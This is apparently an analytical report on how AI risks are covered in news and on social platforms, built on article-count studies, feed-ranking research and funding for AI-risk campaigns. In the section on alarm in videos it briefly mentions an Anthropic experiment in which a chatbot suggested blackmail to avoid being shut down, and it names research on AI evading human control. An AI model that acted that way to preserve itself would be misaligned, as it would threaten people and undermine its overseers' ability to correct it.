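Critics who think extinction gets too much attention often add that it crowds out the harms AI already causes. Testing this requires counting the risks that articles report rather than the people they quote, because journalists may quote the same chief executive on both job losses and extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos have published the two largest counts of this kind. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* covers six countries, and *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers 27. In the 27-country count, existential risk appears in about one in fourteen of the articles that report any harm from AI.

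### A count in six countries

The six countries are the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers began with 40 search terms, such as "deepfake" and "self-driving car", which they drew from *The New York Times* and a public database of AI failures. They searched for these terms in GDELT, an online index of world news, for January 2022 to October 2024 and got 921,057 links. After they removed news aggregators and press-release distributors, 178,172 links remained. Many of those pages were gone or behind a paywall, so they could retrieve only 31,252 articles, about one in six.

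GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identified 20,935 articles that described an effect of an AI system, good or bad. It then summarised each harmful effect in a sentence, which produced 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles. It assigned each harm to one of seven domains from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. The researchers tested these assignments by labelling 300 harms themselves. GPT-4o scored 0.90 against their labels on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

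The table shows the percentage of each country's harm-reporting articles that mention each domain. The columns add up to more than 100 because an article can mention more than one domain.

| Risk domain | US | Britain | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious use | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
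| Discrimination and toxic content | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| *Number of articles* | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

Across all the articles, socioeconomic and environmental harm ranked first, at 36%, and malicious use second, at 33%. That order depends on the United States, which supplied almost two-thirds of the articles. In Britain, India, Australia and Israel, malicious use ranked first. The socioeconomic domain would probably rank high in any country because it is so broad, covering lost jobs, inequality, the devaluing of creative work, the power of a few companies, reckless competition between developers, weak regulation and pollution.

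Some of the national differences may be differences between newspapers. The *Daily Maverick* supplied 72% of the South African articles, and *The Jerusalem Post* supplied 71% of the Israeli ones. The researchers suggest that South Africa's high figure for socioeconomic harm may reflect the importance of social justice there, but it could also have a simpler explanation, that one newspaper covers the subject heavily. The gap between South Africa's 45% and Israel's 25% is too wide to be due to chance in small samples. Israel's one-point lead over the United States on AI system safety is too small to be meaningful, since it rests on only 57 Israeli articles.

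### Malfunction and loss of control in one category

Twenty percent of the American articles mention "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The category's name suggests existential risk, so the figure could be mistaken for proof that the press is obsessed with that risk.

The domain combines five things: AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, AI with dangerous capabilities, AI that works badly, AI whose decisions nobody can explain, and the possible rights of AI systems themselves. A driverless car that misreads a road sign therefore counts the same as a machine that escapes human control. The researchers did not publish separate figures for the five parts.

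Some articles about catastrophe fall under other domains. An article about terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon belongs under malicious use, and one about companies racing to build unsafe systems belongs under socioeconomic harm. So the share of coverage about catastrophe could be higher than 20%.

### Where existential risk ranks

The 27-country study has a separate category for existential risk, which covers human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. Allaham and colleagues used the same news index, period and AI model, and found harms in 16,312 of the 42,853 articles they retrieved. All six countries in their study are among the 27, so the two counts overlap and aren't independent checks on each other.

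| Category | Share of harm-reporting articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, politics and others) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination and others) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (mental health, over-reliance, loss of human qualities) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse, hate, violence) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk came fifth of six, with about 1,180 articles. That is less than 3% of all the AI articles in the sample, since most of them reported no harm.

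It is fairer, though, to compare single risks than to compare 7.2% with 50.6%, because the societal category combines six kinds of harm and the existential category contains only one. Economic harm, including job losses, appeared in 25.3% of the articles, about three and a half times as many as existential risk. Privacy appeared in 13.6% and discrimination in 13.0%, each nearly twice as many as existential risk. Environmental harm appeared in only a quarter as many articles as existential risk. Campaigners against the water and energy use of data centres therefore had better grounds for complaint than trade unionists did, although a low figure for one risk doesn't prove that another took its place.

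GPT-4o was less reliable here than in the six-country study, with an average F1 of 0.60. Allaham and colleagues began with twelve categories and dropped six that GPT-4o identified poorly. Existential risk ranked ninth of the original twelve by number of harms.

Existential risk was one of the categories that GPT-4o handled best. In a test on 1,060 harms that two of the researchers had labelled, it found 95% of the existential ones, but a quarter of the harms it labelled existential were something else. If it made the same errors throughout, the true number of existential harms is about a fifth lower than the published one. The published instructions to GPT-4o also mistakenly define existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, in words that match the description of ethical risks. GPT-4o seems to have relied on the category's name instead, since it could hardly have found 95% of the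 cases using that definition. It is somewhat reassuring that the researchers marked 3.6% of the test harms as existential, close to the 3.5% that GPT-4o marked in the full set.

An older sample points the same way: the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied emphasised AI's current effects over speculative futures.

The share of articles on existential risk varied somewhat by region. It was highest in Europe and the Middle East (9.0% each), lower in North America (6.7%), and lowest in Africa. The figures for Europe and the Middle East mostly reflect three countries, since Britain and Ireland supplied 87% of the European articles and Israel supplied 92% of those from the Middle East.

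Allaham and colleagues found that 23.1% of articles in right-wing outlets in Oceania covered existential risk and 61.5% covered societal risks, but they say such outlets made up only a small part of the sample. Those percentages would fit three and eight articles out of 13.

Given these low shares, extinction is unlikely to have pushed other risks out of the news over the period as a whole. Covering one risk also doesn't necessarily displace another, because an article can discuss several. In both studies, articles that reported any harm mentioned about three on average, and the British articles Horváthová studied covered extinction alongside other risks.

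### Politics and the meaning of a category

Within the United States, the AI risks that outlets report also depend on their politics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* sorts 69 American outlets into five groups by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The left-wing group includes *Vox* and *Slate*, and the right-wing group includes the *Daily Caller* and *Hot Air*.

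| Risk domain | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Framing, the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, explains why right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination. They complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a woman, eight months pregnant, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system flagged her as a carjacking suspect. The outlets differed similarly on malicious use. Those on the right feared that governments would use AI to suppress conservative opinion, while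 those on the left feared that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories.

In coverage of AI system safety, left-wing outlets tended to write about weak technology, such as chatbot safeguards that users could easily break, while right-wing outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control. The researchers illustrate this contrast with examples but don't count how common it is. The 27-country study found a modest difference in the same direction, with 9.1% of harm-reporting articles in right-wing outlets covering existential risk, compared with 6.8% in left-wing ones. These articles predate the second Trump administration and Sacks's talk of an AI panic, so right-wing coverage may have changed since.

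The political groups are also uneven in size, with right-wing outlets supplying only about 6% of the American articles. Socioeconomic harm was most common in the right-of-centre group, at 40.2%. However, *Forbes*, *Fortune* and Fox Business published most of that group's articles, so the figure may reflect the topics business journalists cover more than the fears of moderate conservatives.

### Opinion pages in Sweden

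Both of these studies used English-language articles from across the news. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, looked instead at opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers to study agenda-setting, the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. They found 318 pieces from January 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI, and judged that 74 were really about it. Three researchers divided up the 74 and decided whether each piece's argument centred on a risk.

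Of the 74 pieces, 32 did not discuss risk. Another 31 concerned short-term risks, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, and 11 concerned long-term risks, which the researchers defined as hypothetical scenarios or existential threats. Long-term risk was the subject of 15% of all the pieces and 26% of those about risk. The 26% isn't directly comparable with the 7.2% above, because a hypothetical scenario need not involve extinction. Still, catastrophe could plausibly take up more room in opinion pages, where a writer can spend a whole article on an alarming thesis.

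One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the 11 pieces in the sample that warned of long-term risks. University researchers wrote eight of the 11 without co-authors from industry, and none of the academic authors was a computer scientist. Politicians and nonprofits wrote none. The numbers are tiny, but they show how easily a few people can dominate coverage of one risk in a small country, even when that risk doesn't dominate the wider debate.

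The Swedish study also found that opinion pieces about short-term risks increased sharply from January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, while those about long-term risks increased more modestly. This counts against the strong version of the complaint that talk of extinction crowds out present harms, because pieces about those harms should then have stalled or fallen. But ChatGPT stimulated interest in both, so nobody can say how many more pieces about present harms newspapers would have run without the extinction debate.

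Bruinsma and colleagues report no measure of how often the three readers would have classified the same article the same way. One reader had co-written two of the articles, so the other two readers classified those.

The earlier research they review offers some evidence that coverage differs by country. Xian and colleagues found that American articles about generative AI paid more attention to business, while British and Australian ones paid more to regulation and security. This fits the six-country table, in which malicious use scored highest in Australia and Britain.

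### What the counts miss

Paywalls kept many articles out of both larger samples. In the six-country study, *Forbes* supplied more than twice as many American articles as *The New York Times*, and more than could be expected from the *Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* given their paywalls. Subscribers to serious newspapers may have read about a different mix of risks.

Language is a bigger problem for comparisons between countries. The 27 countries include China, Japan, Germany and France, but only through outlets that publish in English, which many of their citizens never read. No Latin American countries are included. Researchers have counted articles by hand in other languages, but often to answer different questions. For example, the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) examined 498 articles about AI in Danish companies. It classified 47% as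 positive in tone and 32% as neutral, but these figures don't show how many articles discussed extinction.

Counting articles also ignores how prominent or dramatic they are. *TIME*'s "THE END OF HUMANITY" cover would get no extra weight. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on three newspapers, all of which compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. A few articles with such comparisons might stay in readers' minds longer than many about privacy settings, but only research on readers could show this.

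The published figures are averages over 34 months, so existential risk could have dominated the news for a few weeks after the extinction statement of May 2023 and still have accounted for 7.2% overall. Neither study gives the monthly shares that would show whether this happened.

### Newer counts

The two larger datasets end in October 2024, well before the AI incidents and warnings of 2026. No known study gives a comparable share for existential risk after October 2024, but two sources provide partial evidence.

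The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, so it counts events rather than articles. By December 2026 it listed about 19,500 events. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

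The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds that some are gaining attention relative to others. The monitor makes it hard to separate risks from the people who warn about them, because it can apparently record a well-known person's prediction as a hazard. For example, one entry from December 2026 covers warnings of a global collapse in asset prices caused by advanced AI, and its summary opens with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

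The other source is CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for public relations clients. Its report *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) covers 6,006 articles published by 500 major outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026. Risks made up 33% of all mentions of AI's risks and opportunities, up from 28% in 2025. The share of positive articles fell from 57% to 47%. Part of the change may come from the choice of countries, because the 2025 figures, from CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, cover 37 markets.

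The closest thing to existential risk in CARMA's list of risks is "AI systems operating beyond meaningful human oversight", but it matches only loosely, since it could also describe a welfare office that lets software refuse claims unchecked. This was the leading risk in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in the first half of 2026. In a separate ranking of the reasons articles gave for distrusting AI, job losses came first with 20%, followed by misinformation with 19% and cybercrime with 18%. Loss of oversight had 13%, and the danger of AI helping people make biological or chemical weapons had 1%. Sanchis also tracked 16 common storylines. "AI as an existential threat" ranked below the top four, which were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the arms race.

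CARMA publishes little about how it classified the articles, so small differences between these percentages are not reliable. Still, loss of human oversight slipped down the list of risks even as Anthropic, whose chief executive warns publicly of catastrophe, went from 4% to 17% of the coverage of AI companies. Sanchis attributes Anthropic's rise to its disputes with the US government over export controls and military AI.

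## Do social platforms concentrate attention on a few accounts?

Most public posts on X and similar platforms show how many likes and reposts they have, so researchers can measure attention there more directly than in newspapers. They have found that attention is extremely concentrated on at least one subject other than AI risk, and have found signs that X's ranking of posts extended the reach of its owner, Elon Musk. But no known study reports what share of the attention to posts about AI risk goes to the ten most visible people or the top 1% of accounts.

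### How a small lead becomes a large one

A post first reaches an account's followers, some of whom repost it to their own followers. Suppose one follower in a thousand reposts it, and each repost reaches 200 new people. A post from an account with a million followers then reaches 1.2 million people, while one from an account with a thousand followers reaches 1,200. Reposting enlarges both audiences but leaves the ratio between them at a thousand to one.

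Ranking can widen that ratio. If the platform shows strangers any post with more than 100 reposts, they will see the large account's post, which has 1,000, but not the small account's, which has one, even if readers like both equally. A post's place in the feed also matters. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on an imitation of Reddit's front page. Lower-ranked posts got about 40% less engagement, although participants rarely gave rank as a reason for their choices.

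In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated a platform where 1,000 artificial users reacted to posts picked at random from a feed of 12, regardless of merit. When the feed ranked posts by popularity, a small set of posts and creators got most of the exposure, and early engagement predicted later exposure almost perfectly. When the feed prioritized popular posts from followed accounts, more posts circulated, but exposure shifted towards the best-connected creators. A feed based on the tastes of similar users kept nearly every active post in circulation. Concentration therefore depends heavily on the ranking rule, and real platforms combine many rules that outsiders can't see.

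An author's history on a feed can matter more than the size of their following. Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, lets anyone publish a custom feed with its own ranking. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (Wang and Singhal, 2026) found 64,853 cases in which different people had posted exactly the same text at about the same time. In a third of the cases, one copy made a feed's top 50 and another didn't. When one author was new to the feed and the other had appeared on it before, the returning author's copy usually ranked higher, and it did so 74% of the time even when the newcomer had more followers. The researchers couldn't see how most of the feeds worked, so some may deliberately favour certain authors. Still, a choice of many independent feeds didn't give newcomers an equal chance.

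Journalists carry some of this inequality into the news. *Embedding Elites* (2024) examined news articles that reproduced posts from Twitter (now X) and found that they did so most often to relay the opinions of elites. Research reviewed in *More inclusive and on wider sources* (2024) found that journalists on Twitter talked mostly with other journalists and politicians. An executive's post can therefore become a quotation in an article, which may bring the executive more followers. This could reinforce the newsroom habits that keep the same experts in the news, but neither work measures how often it happens in coverage of AI.

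### What X's ranking changed

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's ranking showed people with what they would have seen in a chronological feed. The data came from February 2023, a few months after Musk bought the company. The researchers matched 188 left-leaning American users with 188 right-leaning ones and recorded which accounts appeared in each person's two feeds.

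The ranked feeds contained about 11,800 different accounts, compared with 22,900 in the chronological feeds. A measure of centralization, which runs from 0 when all accounts reach equally many people to 1 when a single account dominates, rose from 0.24 to 0.46. This rise does not by itself show a general shift of attention to an elite, because the measure depends almost entirely on the most visible account when thousands of others reach only one or two participants each. Musk's account was the most visible in both types of feed, appearing in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179, or nearly half of them. The US president's account was second in both, appearing in the chronological feeds of 74 participants and the ranked feeds of 68.

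When each account is counted once for every participant who saw it, the top ten accounts' share of the total also rose, from about 1.6% in the chronological feeds to 3.4% in the ranked ones. *The New York Times*, the Associated Press, CNN, *The Washington Post*, BBC World and Fox News all dropped out of the top ten in the ranked feeds, and partisan commentators took most of their places. Accounts gained more visibility if Musk had replied to them or reposted them, or if they posted more agitating content.

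These comparisons of feeds can't separate a company decision to promote someone from the effect of users' own likes, which the ranking had partly learned from. They matter for the AI debate because a month later Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause. Nobody has published a count of how many people learned of the letter through his account.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds.

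| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Median likes per post | 40 | 933 |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |

The medians are more informative than the averages, which a few very popular posts can raise. The median post in the ranked feed had over 20 times as many likes as the median post in the chronological feed. Ranking caused some of those likes, so the gap only partly reflects how popular the posts were to begin with.

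Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. It also moved their opinions on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations. They became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people already on the ranked feed did not unfollow such accounts when the researchers switched them to the chronological one. Ranking can therefore give an account followers who remain even after ranking is turned off.

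Switching to a chronological feed might still spread attention somewhat more evenly. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model of users and the leading accounts they repost. It estimates that a chronological feed would reduce reposts by 1.5 per user on average and distribute them more evenly among those accounts. Users in the model can see only leading accounts they have already reposted, so it can't show whether unknown people would gain attention.

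### Executives and critics on AI layoffs

The most direct attempt to compare camps in the AI debate on X concerns jobs. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) compares "capital" posts, which stressed productivity and opportunity, with "labour" posts, which stressed job losses. Bose collected the posts in one week in May 2026 and scored each by adding its likes, twice its reposts, and one and a half times its quote posts.

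| Sample | Capital posts | Labour posts | Ratio of average scores (capital ÷ labour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 168 | 224 | 1.09 |
| Named accounts | 61 | 35 | 3.12 |
| Combined and expanded | 366 | 397 | 4.18 |

The keyword search looked for phrases such as "AI productivity gains" and "AI took my job", and found no significant difference. Bose considers this sample too noisy because it included spam, irony and news links. Bose then picked ten executives, investors and AI researchers, including Sam Altman and Yann LeCun, and ten people on the labour side, mostly journalists and technology commentators. This second sample produced the 3.12-fold advantage for capital.

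But the published follower counts show that the second sample contains posts from only three of the 20 accounts. The labour posts come from accounts with an average of exactly 725,000 followers. Trung Phan, a technology journalist, has that many, the largest following on the labour side, so all 35 posts must be his. The average on the capital side, 6,747,541, matches 49 posts from Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, and 12 from Altman. The result therefore compares two chief executives with one journalist, and can't show how researchers fare, or workers who have lost their jobs. A statistical test on 96 posts also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because posts from the same account aren't independent.

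Bose tried to allow for the executives' larger followings by dividing each score by the logarithm of the account's follower count, which left a ratio of 2.69 in the executives' favor. But logarithms shrink large differences, so although the executives' posts came from accounts with 9.3 times as many followers on average, the adjustment treats this as a difference of about 16%. Dividing by the follower count itself gives Phan about three times as much engagement per follower as the executives. That probably overcorrects, since large accounts tend to get less engagement per follower. In a regression that included follower counts, the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but three accounts are too few to separate the effect of being an executive from the effect of being famous.

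The third sample combines the first two with further posts from the named accounts, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Bose describes its 763 posts as coming from 20 named accounts, but about half seem to be the earlier keyword posts. On Reddit, where people vote on posts within forums, Bose compared 647 posts and found almost equal average scores for the two sides. This fits the idea that large personal followings produce the gap on X, though the Reddit data compares whole forums rather than people.

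Even a reliable gap in engagement wouldn't show that readers agreed with the executives. Their posts received 23 times as many replies as Phan's, and some of those replies may have been angry.

### AI communities on Bluesky

In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) studied how discussions start and spread. They used public lists of recommended accounts to identify 11 academic communities and six AI-related ones, including researchers and activists for and against AI. They then collected the members' posts and mapped who followed whom.

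Their test case was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A week later, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's US download chart and technology shares fell sharply. The researchers tracked posts containing "DeepSeek" and separated two causes of growth in the conversation. People who began posting about it without following anyone already doing so had presumably heard the news elsewhere. The researchers attributed further growth to spread through follows, using an epidemic model. The model's main output is a reproduction number. A conversation can grow through the network when this number is above 1, but dies out when it is below 1 unless outside news sustains it.

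Outside news affected the two activist groups almost equally, raising the rate at which members started posting to about 110 times its normal level. But the conversation spread further among pro-AI activists, with a peak reproduction number of 1.8 compared with 1.1 among anti-AI activists. The groups are small, and only about 70 pro-AI and 94 anti-AI activists posted about DeepSeek. A model like this also can't easily distinguish influence from similarity, because people who follow each other may read the same news a few hours apart.

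The study is about communities, so it doesn't report the top 1% of accounts' share of engagement, but its figures show some inequality between individuals. In the AI research community, the most-followed account had 753 followers among the 1,826 members, about seven times the average. The most prolific member wrote 137 posts about DeepSeek, roughly a sixth of that community's total. However, post counts don't measure readership, and a conversation about a new model and falling share prices isn't necessarily about AI risk.

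Two studies of Twitter come closer to AI risk. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) maps the conversation around the 2023 open letter and tracks the words "risk", "danger" and "harm". *ChatGPT in education* (2023) examines which accounts people mentioned when they worried about ChatGPT in schools and universities. Of the 101 most-mentioned accounts, 55 belonged to individuals and 58 were unverified, so the list was not limited to celebrities. But technology accounts held the top three places for nearly every kind of worry, and many of the technology accounts on the list belonged to large companies or to figures such as Musk and Altman. People may have mentioned OpenAI just because it made the product, so mentions are weak evidence of whose opinions they were reading.

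### A comparison with Hezbollah

If a study found that 1% of accounts received most of the attention to AI risk, we would still need to compare that with other topics. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (Soufan, 2026) provides a comparison from a topic unconnected to AI companies or AI safety donors. Soufan collected 15,767 Arabic posts about Hezbollah, the Lebanese political party and armed group, from the first eight days of March 2026, and added up the likes, reposts and replies that each of the 8,148 users received.

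The top 1% of users, 81 accounts, received 61.5% of the engagement, and the top 10% received 96.2%. On average, the 81 accounts each received about 160 times as much engagement as other users. They included news outlets, commentators, activists, official spokespeople and a few parody accounts, and more than half had over 100,000 followers. Accounts that presented themselves as media made up 10.4% of users and received 25.2% of the engagement.

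X's search returns only some of the matching posts, so the exact shares are uncertain. The short period probably raises them, because most users posted only once or twice and one viral post could put an unknown person in the top 1%. But concentration on this scale can clearly occur without a technology industry or a network of wealthy donors, so high concentration alone would not show that the AI debate is unusual. Critics would need to show that attention to AI risk is more concentrated than attention to other subjects over a similar period, or that the people at the top are less representative.

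### The reward for alarm

Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told a gathering of creators in Berkeley that one of his videos flopped until he changed its title. The video described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and that the video then drew 10 million views.

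This is a very pure example of framing, and it shows how a platform can reward alarm even when nobody at the company prefers it. More people click on a video with a frightening title, and a system that recommends whatever people are likely to watch then shows it to more of them. Creators notice and write more titles like it. Spartz has since turned to stories about how superhuman AI might take over, which he says evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

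The story is one creator's account of one success, and without a simultaneous test of both titles, nobody can say how many of the 10 million views came from the change. AI content can also win an audience without alarm. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), a study of YouTube videos, found that creative, entertaining and practical content about AI tended to get more views, likes and comments, while speculation about the future tended to be more common on smaller channels.

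Field experiments on political posts also suggest that platforms could reward alarm less without losing many users. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during a ten-day study. Moving hostile partisan posts down made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and adding more of them made people feel 2.5 degrees colder. Neither change significantly affected time spent on X or rates of liking and reposting.

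Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of X, Facebook and Reddit over six months. Most of the rankings favoured posts likely to appeal across political divides. Together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes. These effects are small, and posts about party politics may behave differently from videos about chatbots killing people.

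### Forums, newsletters and podcasts

Some channels may matter more because of who uses them than because of how many people do. One example is LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, though the evidence for its influence is largely testimony, such as Oliver Habryka's claim about the leaders of AI companies. No known study traces how often arguments move to X or into newspapers from LessWrong or from Substack, a newsletter service on which Scott Alexander and many other writers on AI publish. Newsletters go to subscribers by email, so a writer with an established list depends less on a platform's ranking but still has to attract new readers.

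Abramovitch's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* is a rough attempt to measure attention to video and podcasts. It estimates how many minutes people had spent watching AI safety channels on YouTube. Manifund, which published the analysis, helps to fund such videos. Abramovitch multiplied each video's views by its length and by the share of it that people typically watched, using 33% where creators had supplied no figure.

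One of the creators replied that this was far too generous to podcasts. Viewers watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video but only 12% of that creator's most popular podcasts. At that rate, each viewer would still watch about 14 minutes of a two-hour podcast, compared with about five minutes of the short video, so long conversations can hold a small audience for longer. The creator also pointed out that Abramovitch had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with the whole channel's 17 million views, when the podcast itself had about a million. Some podcasters also buy advertising that inflates their view counts, and YouTube figures leave out people who only listen.

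Audience figures alone can't measure how much a podcast matters. Abramovitch and Austin Chen of Manifund disagreed about whether to include Dwarkesh Patel. Chen thought Patel's long interviews reached important people, but Abramovitch left him out because few of the episodes were about AI safety and nobody named him in an informal poll about AI safety YouTubers. Nearly everyone in that poll first thought of Robert Miles, who has made explanatory videos for about ten years, and a few said they worked in AI safety partly because of him.

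## Who pays to spread messages about AI risk, and why?

Robert Miles built an audience over about ten years, but a campaign with money can pay to reach someone else's. ControlAI, a British AI safety nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 with all the videos on its own YouTube channel. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. An episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

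These figures measure exposure and don't show whether viewers were persuaded. SciShow already had a large audience, and many of those viewers would probably have watched an episode on another subject. ControlAI paid for the episode to cover AI risk, but Hank Green, the YouTube star who did the paid post, leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

### Creators on both sides

The AI safety community turned to social video only recently. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. Videos about workplace automation counted, as did videos about catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, has funded 30 projects since it launched a media programme in 2025, and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

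The institute also buys advertising. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced that it could spend up to $8 million on a campaign starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The ads praise the hands that built America, and the announcement dwells on lost jobs and chatbots that harm children, without mentioning extinction. A group founded to prevent extreme, large-scale risks is therefore paying to spread other worries, presumably because more people already share them. This weakens the complaint that safety donors use their money to make everyone talk about extinction. The campaign does fit Nirit Weiss-Blatt's description of the movement as "top down", because a think tank designed and paid for it, even though it promises to take the debate out of Washington and Silicon Valley.

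Opponents of strict rules pay creators too. Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a political network that wants light regulation. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals, such as $5,000 per TikTok video, to present China's progress in AI as a threat. Long excerpts from her article appear in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a hostile press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies. In the sample script, a parent worries that China might get "personal data from me and my kids" and take American jobs.

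In an earlier, gentler phase of the campaign, creators praised American AI while showing family routines or productivity tips, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Uche Madson, who posts about motherhood, told 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI was important. Some creators turned the work down because the focus on China made them uncomfortable.

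So the industry's allies also spread a message about AI risk, but they warn that another country will win the AI race. As with ControlAI, the known numbers are weak evidence of influence. Madson's follower count of 412,000 doesn't measure how many people watched the video, let alone believed it.

### How grants built a community

Safety donors started funding video late, and it is a small part of what they have paid for. The two best-known donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Over the past decade, such donors funded nonprofits and grants aimed at elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that this funding created a pipeline of people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

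Jeffrey Ladish's career led from a job in AI to research, then to publicity, and then to training new communicators. Ladish worked on security at Anthropic, left in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. Ladish later appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, which had 5.8 million views, and then took the stage to advise the Frame fellows on how to talk about catastrophe. These connections don't require a central plan, only a donor who keeps funding institutions where people with similar concerns meet.

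Online forums help direct money as well as ideas. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* describes many LessWrong posts about political giving, including threads that urge readers to support particular candidates. Anthropic employees gave to some of the same candidates. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state AI safety law, received $186,000 from them, and Scott Wiener, who led a similar effort in California, received more than $110,000. The employees may have donated because of the threads or because they liked both men's legislation.

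This kind of growth can concentrate influence within the community. Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argues that when Anthropic looked for a political group to fund, only a few were run by experienced operatives. Employees of AI companies who wanted advice on giving found the same few groups. The biggest networks then attracted more money and became more influential, much as a scientist quoted by one reporter becomes easier for the next to find.

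### Money in the 2026 elections

The largest sums went into politics. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a $100 million network of super PACs, and that it planned to support candidates in both parties who were friendly to the AI industry and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Public First started months later to counter Leading the Future.

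| | Leading the Future and affiliates | Public First Action and affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | One light national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards for advanced AI |
| Money raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by spring 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spending on Bores's race for Congress | Over $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |

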